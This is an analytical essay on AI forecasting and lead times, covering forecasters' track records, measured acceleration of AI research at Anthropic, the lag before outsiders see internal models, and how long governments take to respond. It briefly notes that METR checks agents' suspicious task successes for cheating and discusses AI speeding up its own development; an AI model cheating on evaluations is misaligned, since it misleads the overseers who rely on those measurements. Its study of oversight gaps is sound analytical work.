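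A steep fall in loss could still be a precursor. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge that later training teaches it to use. If that is right, a better base model today may allow larger gains from reinforcement learning in a few months, so test scores would improve some time after the loss fell. Nobody has measured that delay. GPT-4.5 shows that it can be long, or that a low loss may lead to little until developers find the right way to build on it.

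Even with perfect loss figures, a developer would struggle to tell which skills a model would have. Scores on exams such as MMLU begin to rise at a certain level of loss. That level would be a very useful precursor if known in advance, but researchers found it by looking at models that had already passed it. When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

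The figures also came late for outsiders. Loss began to fall faster in about February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the series until 22 November. By then, people were already using the models on the steep part of the curve, and could learn more by testing them than from their loss. The exception was one unreleased internal model, which had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers could tell from this that OpenAI had a stronger base model than any it had released, but not what it would be able to do or when.

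## Did forecasters see the arrivals coming?

A precursor gives warning only if the people who see it draw the right conclusion. Published forecasts are a good way to check whether they do, because forecasters commit to a date or a probability before they know the outcome. Since 2021, high test scores and mathematical results have mostly arrived earlier than forecasters expected, sometimes by years. Forecasters have been more likely to expect robots, help with laboratory work and full automation too early. When a capability arrives before its forecast date, people have less warning than they expected. If it arrives later, the warning was false, and they may have paid for defences they didn't need yet.

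### One day in June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at the University of California, Berkeley, had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, estimated the best score any AI system would have on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

For 2022, forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual records were 50.3% and about 68%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). Both were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognising images that someone has tampered with.

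The MATH result is less clear than it looks, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecasts came due. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 is better evidence that forecasters underestimated progress. They expected a score just over 50%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but Minerva reached 50% in 2022.

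Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be above 50.3% in 2026, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the miss.

Some people seem to have learned a lot from the surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June, and both results fell near the middle of his range. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models' methods would already give 74.2%.

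### Two chances in a hundred

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and some of them "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in earlier tournaments (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Three years later, the institute published the probabilities they had given to what then happened in AI, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

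| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the maths olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results beat expectations, which suggests that the forecasters underestimated advances in language models. The results aren't independent evidence, because the same advances lay behind all four. The olympiad result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen.

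Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Forecasters underestimated progress partly because some hadn't heard about recent results. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the MATH record in 2024 would be below 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt suggested that the AI experts did better in that round partly because they already knew about Minerva. By the second round, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's results as a reason not to underestimate progress.

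### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Their forecasts were fairly accurate at first. Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the milestones had been reached by February 2023, compared with about nine forecast. Moving every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate. But the errors partly cancelled out, because AI had progressed faster than expected at text and coding and more slowly at games and robotics.

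Researchers' forecasts were much worse when Grace repeated the survey with about 740 people in summer 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than this group expected and none that came later. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey was taken. For example, the researchers expected a program to beat professional poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which they had thought were four to ten years away.

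Grading like this is subjective. Levermore and Alexander disagreed, for instance, about whether AI could yet write a good high-school essay. But the 2022 forecasts would count as accurate only under very generous grading.

Alexander's explanation is that people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, halfway between the zero expected if researchers had stuck to their dates and the six expected if they had stuck to the same number of years. Forecasters with this habit can look very accurate in 2016 and terrible in 2022 without having become any worse at forecasting.

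Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The wording of the question affected the forecast even more than the year of the survey did. Researchers asked for the date of a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

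The same researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, came three years later. The survey required AI to work without further human input, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so a strict judge might not count it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) asked about a looser milestone, which the proof clearly meets. The median forecast among its 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The proof came about a year after the report was published.

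### Close observers, looking one year ahead

People who follow AI closely do better, at least over short periods. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so the group believed in fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median answers with the results.

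| Question | Value at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
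| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The starting values are a little misleading because OpenAI's o3 had raised the software score to 71.7% and the maths score to 24% by the time many people answered, and the revenue figure was out of date. The worst benchmark forecast was for hacking. Some forecasters had reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high scores on such a test because high scores would attract scrutiny.

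Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, published new forecasts on 14 January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. At the time, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. By early March, she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). If she was right, even a plan based on her fast case would have been too slow. Growth from 4 hours 49 minutes to 100 hours in a year would pass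 24 hours in about mid-July, more than five months earlier than her January median.

She also expected the best model to reach 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of December. According to *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra, announced about four months earlier on 3 September, scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

Cotra had also listed ten concrete tasks, five that she thought AI would probably manage in 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't. When she scored them in August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, a milestone expected in a year would arrive three or four months early. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, with AI systems getting full marks at the olympiad. Making videos and organising events were roughly on schedule, though there were no reports yet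 of AI planning a wedding.

Specialists also seem to have underestimated how much AI research would speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either, but in November METR estimated a factor of about two. If that is right, capabilities that someone using Greenblatt's figures expected in December would arrive in July or August. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, however, so the top of his forecast could still be correct.

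### Forecasts that came too early

The most famous early forecasts are about human-level AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain's and predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which recounts these forecasts, describes the method's record as surprisingly good. That is fair to Kurzweil and Legg, but Moravec's first date passed 16 years ago without human-level AI.

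Many promises about driverless cars have not been kept. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began paid rides in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each.

AI researchers also expected some less glamorous milestones too early. In 2016 they expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and were 90% sure it would do so by 2022. It still hadn't when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. Folding laundry as well as a shop worker, which the 2016 group expected by about the end of 2021, was also late. The 2022 group expected AI to master Angry Birds before reaching any other milestone. They also predicted the order of milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they thought would come soonest and the ones that did.

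It can be hard to tell whether a forecast is too early or too late before its date arrives. In April 2025, the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. In December its developers replaced it with one that gave 2032, mainly because they now thought AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later METR's estimate of the speed-up came out, and Mowshowitz considered it several months ahead of the original scenario. The December revision may have been a mistake, but only full automation of coding well before 2032 would confirm that.

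### High scores, little help at the bench

Many people suspect that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate what it does in practice. Virology is the best field for checking this because the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of both.

One virology test asks how to fix problems in experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030. Within months, in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was found to have done so already. The experts had put the yearly risk of a large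 human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level.

Forecasts of how much AI would help in practice erred in the other direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would finish all three tasks.

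| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did no better than the other group. After seeing this result, the forecasters predicted that 11% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030. They had earlier expected 27%, which was at least four and a half years too early by their later estimate.

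Outside virology, the pattern is much weaker. The 421 forecasters underestimated revenue, which is a practical effect, by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 showed the opposite pattern, because she was somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue.

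A better dividing line may be whether the work happens on a computer. Most of the forecasts that were too early involve manual work, driving or laboratory work, and most that were too late involve text, code or mathematics. Angry Birds and party planning are exceptions. Planning a party takes little more than email and a phone, but it also depends on other people. AI had not clearly managed it by August 2026, though Cotra gave it an 80% chance for the year.

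### How many months, and which methods?

The errors look like this in months. These are prominent cases, not a random sample.

| Forecast | When made | Expected | What happened | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score above 50% | August 2021 | June 2025 | June 2022 | 36 lost |
| Five tasks that ChatGPT could do | Summer 2022 | In 4 to 10 years | In 3 months | 45 to 117 lost |
| Matching the best virologists' team | By early 2025 | 2030 or later | April 2025 | At least 56 lost |
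| AI revenue rate of $16 billion | End of 2024 | December 2025 | About August 2025 | About 5 lost |
| Capabilities index of 169 | January 2026 | December 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 lost |
| Angry Birds champion | 2016 | 2020 | Not by 2023 | At least 24 false |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | Not by June 2025 | At least 54 false |
| Human-level AI (Moravec) | 1988 | 2010 | Not by December 2026 | At least 190 false |

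The revenue date assumes steady growth from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion. The recent errors are smaller mostly because the forecasts covered only a year, and a one-year forecast can't be more than twelve months too late. Cotra's index forecast was too late by about a third of the forecast period, and the MATH forecast by more than three quarters. Cotra's error is still smaller by this measure, but two cases can't show that forecasting has improved.

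No group of forecasters was best at everything. On MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He was grading his own forecasts alongside the others, used only two benchmarks, and had to judge the tournament's 2024 forecasts before the results were in. In the laboratory trial, the superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. Knowing the field seems to have helped people hear about Minerva, but it didn't help them predict how well novices would do laboratory work.

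Across the 38 tournament questions that the institute could grade, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of those questions, however, were about things that change slowly. For MATH in 2022, a forecast of no change would have been 6.9%, even worse than Hypermind's. Cotra also started with a trend line, which misled her because the trend was getting steeper.

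Metaculus has the longest record. Alexander reported that its forecasts on 56 AI questions were clearly better than a simple statistical rule, but the improvement was smaller than across all 1,373 questions examined. The AI questions may just have been harder. There is hardly any record to grade on the largest question, when AI will match people at most valuable work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommend choosing in advance which observable events should make people rethink their plans.

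Cotra's January forecast was badly off, but within two months she had compared it with new evidence and revised it. If her revised guess was right, someone who followed her forecasts still had about four months' notice before models reached 24 hours. By contrast, the researchers who were still waiting for a poker program in 2022 had missed its arrival three years earlier.

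## Has the lead time become shorter?

Lead times for coding and mathematics are probably about half what they were before 2024, because models now improve roughly twice as fast. There is little sign that models need less improvement to get from a first signal to dependable use. People outside the AI companies have also lost some lead time because testing has become slower and less precise. There is much less evidence for work that depends on judgement, and hardly any for robots.

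### Distance, pace and delay

A lead time depends on how much models still have to improve after the precursor and on how fast they are improving. Usable lead time also depends on the delay before people notice and believe the precursor:

usable lead time = distance / pace − delay

If the amount of progress needed between the signal and the capability is fixed, progress that is twice as fast halves the lead time. For example, two doublings of the time horizon take 14 months if each takes seven months, but seven months if each takes three and a half.

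The delay doesn't shrink when progress speeds up, so usable lead time falls by more than half. Suppose a precursor appears 10 points before arrival on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and outsiders take four months to hear about it:

| Pace of the best models | Lead time | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 20 months | 16 months |
| 14 points a year | 8.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 28 points a year | 4.3 months | 9 days |

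The first pace is Epoch AI's estimate for models without reasoning training, and the second is its estimate for models with it. The third is close to the pace of the best public models between June and November 2026.

### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues built the index from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A program adjusts every model's capability, and every benchmark's difficulty and slope, until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that were scored on the benchmarks of both. The public version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that progress is steady or has sped up.

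Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later put the acceleration at 90%, starting in the same month. It also reports that, on the public scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with six for models without reasoning. But the earlier period included an unusually slow stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, when the best score in Epoch's table rose by only 0.3 points.

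Time horizons also appear to be growing faster. METR's estimate of their doubling time fell from about seven months in its 2025 paper to 3.6 months by November 2026, which raises the implied annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69*C*), where *C* is the model's capability. With this conversion, their rates of progress before and after April 2024 imply doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. These are close to METR's figures but don't independently confirm them, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data.

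Part of the change in doubling time may come from the task-length scale. Fithian found that difficulty changes little between 2 and 30 minutes, so models improving at a steady pace would cross that range quickly. The best models crossed much of it during 2024. Difficulty rises almost evenly across the rest of the scale, so the scale can't explain the fast doublings since then.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

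METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives evidence of a second speed-up. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic keeps its own version of the capabilities index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. To measure acceleration, an analyst splits the scores at a chosen model, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

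METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. A lead time of 12 months at the old pace would be 9.2 months at 1.3 times that pace, 6.3 months at 1.9 times and 4 months at 3 times.

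When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Neither has been confirmed, so applying Anthropic's figure to the whole industry would be risky.

Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. It cut estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, among other material. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR also disclosed that one member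 of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that's right, the pace could keep rising as models improve. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

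Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI help a doubling requires. Training compute isn't growing any faster, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and researchers' time. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments isn't growing faster either, researchers' effective labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She thinks the true figure is now about ten times, because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, and her estimate depends heavily on those simple assumptions. If she is right that each further improvement takes more work, AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

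### A jump or a steeper slope?

A sudden jump and a lasting increase in pace can look alike for several months, but they affect later lead times differently. If models gain 15 points a year, a capability 20 points away has a lead time of 16 months. A one-off jump of five points cuts that to 12 months, but the next capability at the same distance again has a lead time of 16 months. Doubling the pace cuts the lead time to eight months for this capability and every later one at that distance.

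The 2024 change seems to have been both a jump and a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and tested how well each predicted the next six months. It used the capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML. On the first three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

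Anthropic's data are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the data from its public models alone could reflect a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out, because including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and still needed a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The figure rose to 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect research. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one. However, the error bars are wide enough that the change in slope could be noise. dprkay also worries that benchmark designers respond to the latest models, which might push the scores towards straight lines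 whatever the true pace.

The jump may also have had a temporary cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its own trend implied. If so, later models could return to a slower pace.

Scores on Epoch AI's public index have so far kept rising faster than the old pace of 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. If there had been a single jump in the spring and then a return to the old pace, the score would have risen about six points in those five months. It rose 11.5, or about 28 points a year. Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way, and that alone means the pace could be anywhere from 20 to 35 points a year. Even the low end is faster than the old pace, though five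 months is a short period to judge from.

### Has the distance shrunk?

Models took 39 months to solve MMLU and ten months to reach the human baseline on GPQA Diamond. This comparison leaves out the recent tests that models haven't solved yet, so it is weak evidence that models solve newer tests sooner.

A fairer comparison is how many tests models solved within a fixed period. Of five language and reasoning benchmarks released between 2018 and 2021, models solved two (GLUE and SuperGLUE) within about 20 months. Of four released between 2023 and March 2025, they solved two (GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2) in that time, and perhaps a third, SWE-bench Verified, depending on where its ceiling is. The fourth, Humanity's Last Exam, is still unsolved. The difference between two out of five and two or three out of four is no evidence of a trend, especially as these are all well-known tests rather than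 a random sample.

This is consistent with the evidence on pace. Ho and colleagues found that benchmarks have become harder as models have improved. If designers make benchmarks that are further beyond current models' abilities, the intervals can stay the same even though models improve faster.

Tests by the same designers are somewhat easier to compare. Models took 73 months from release to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and at most 16 on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC-AGI-1 scores were close to zero for most of those 73 months. The time from a frontier model's first score of a few per cent to 90% was 19 months on ARC-AGI-1 and at most 14 on ARC-AGI-2. This is a fall of about a quarter, much smaller than the fall from 73 months to 16.

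On METR's software tasks, the gap between the task lengths that models complete with 50% and 80% success may have grown. It was two doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between two and 3.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the correction for noise. At 3.4 doublings, the wider gap would cancel most of the reduction in lead time from faster doubling.

Progress between the two levels can still be quick. According to an Anthropic figure reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. There is no similar figure from 2023 or 2024, so we can't tell from this case whether the interval used to be longer.

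### Slower and rougher measurement

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise in February, when Opus 4.6's horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the late-2026 pace. Someone using that estimate to time a precursor could have been wrong by more than the lag between occasional and dependable success.

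In November, Kinniment and colleagues published new results with much longer tasks, some more open-ended. Longer tasks make some measurement possible again, but it is harder to time people on them.

Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. An agent makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and people then check suspicious successes for cheating. Comparing METR's update log with release dates gives a rough estimate of how long the public waits for results. For seven closed models that METR added between April and September 2025, the median delay after release was one day. For eight added between December 2025 and May 2026, the median was about a month, and the result for Gemini 3 Pro came 77 days after release.

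The comparison partly reflects when METR got access to the models. METR can't have tested a model in a day, so it must have had access to several of the 2025 models before their release. As of May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### How far ahead the companies' own models are

Outsiders can't measure a model at all while a company keeps it private. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release, but few companies publish such dates. The following cases give a rough estimate:

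| Model | Existed inside the company | Public access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | By December 2024 | April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Some weeks before 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI's base model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra | By 22 November 2026 | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 2 weeks |

Three to four months seems a reasonable estimate of the lead time for a major model, but it is based on only two complete cases. It is probably low, because the lead time is measured from when outsiders had evidence of the model rather than when the company first had the model. Fable 5's safeguards also kept some of Mythos Preview's capabilities from the public.

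Some internal models are only slightly better than public ones. On METR's graph, two unreleased Anthropic models have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay believes they are different versions of the same underlying models and calculates that the gap equals about three weeks of progress.

There is no clear evidence that companies now hold models back for longer than they used to. But the same delay now hides more progress, because capabilities are improving faster. A delay of three and a half months amounts to less than two index points when the index rises six points a year, but about eight when it rises 28 points a year.

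How much secrecy affects the lead time depends on what counts as arrival. If arrival means public release, secrecy delays the precursor and the arrival by about the same amount, so the lead time hardly changes. If the danger comes from what models do inside the company that built them, outsiders lose the whole interval.

Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning level for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that level by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

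In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version therefore had a reasonable estimate, but it was presented as more reassuring than it was.

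### Could outsiders spot the next speed-up?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their index would reveal a sudden change in the pace of improvement. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which models start improving twice as fast. A program then searched for the point where the trend changed and compared the slopes on either side. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the program detected the change within two to three months.

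Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The program also raised false alarms, reporting a speed-up 38% of the time on average when the artificial models didn't speed up, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If one period in five contained a real speed-up and the program caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct.

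On real data, the program found the April 2024 speed-up but measured it as 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold for an alarm. Anyone applying the threshold strictly would have ignored the clearest speed-up on record. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right given these results.

The simulation also assumes that scores are available as soon as models exist. If companies keep new models private for three or four months, outsiders would detect a speed-up five to seven months after it began. By then, at double the old pace, models would have made as much progress as they previously made in 10 to 14 months. METR published its estimate for Anthropic 13 months after the speed-up began, although Anthropic had published lower estimates in the meantime. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before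 METR's estimate, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

### Where the gap may not have narrowed

Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on three of four measures, all heavily weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

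Models did poorly on METR's judgement tasks, but it is similarly unclear whether they are catching up faster than before, because there are so few earlier measurements. Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and thinks the subject needs much more study.

Progress in other fields may follow a similar pattern from a lower starting point. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon were a hundredth of software's and doubled just as fast, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the late-2026 pace. People in that field could use progress in software as a precursor signal.

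Company revenue is a rough check on whether customers are getting useful work out of models sooner. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even if neither company had sped up.

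Robotics has no comparable index or measured doubling time. Driverless cars took fifteen years to get from the desert race to a public taxi service, and the dates AI researchers forecast for laundry-folding robots were too early. Better language models may help robots understand instructions, but companies still have to build the machines, collect data from the physical world and test them for rare accidents. A company can run a thousand coding tests in about a day, while a fleet of cars has to drive for months to encounter enough unusual road closures. If building, data collection and testing take most of the time, halving the doubling time for software would shorten the lead time for robots only slightly.

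## Is the lead time long enough for a governance response?

The lead time is usually long enough for a company to test or withhold a model, but too short for a government to write a new law in response. The best early sign of expert-level hacking came eight months before the capability. California took twelve months to pass a fairly modest AI law and bring it into force, and the European Union took more than five years for a broad one. Governments can respond much faster if they already have the legal powers, the testers and the test results. The purpose of limits on AI development, such as a cap on pretraining loss, would be to lengthen the lead time.

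### How long official measures take

Response time runs from a decision to act until the measure takes effect. Like lead time, it depends on where one starts and stops the clock. The EU's AI Act has the best-documented stages:

| Stage | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and member states agree on the main points | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
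| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Older general-purpose models have to comply | 2 August 2027 | 75 |

The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote most of those in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The EU took 44 months from that release to get powers it could use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview almost four months before those powers began.

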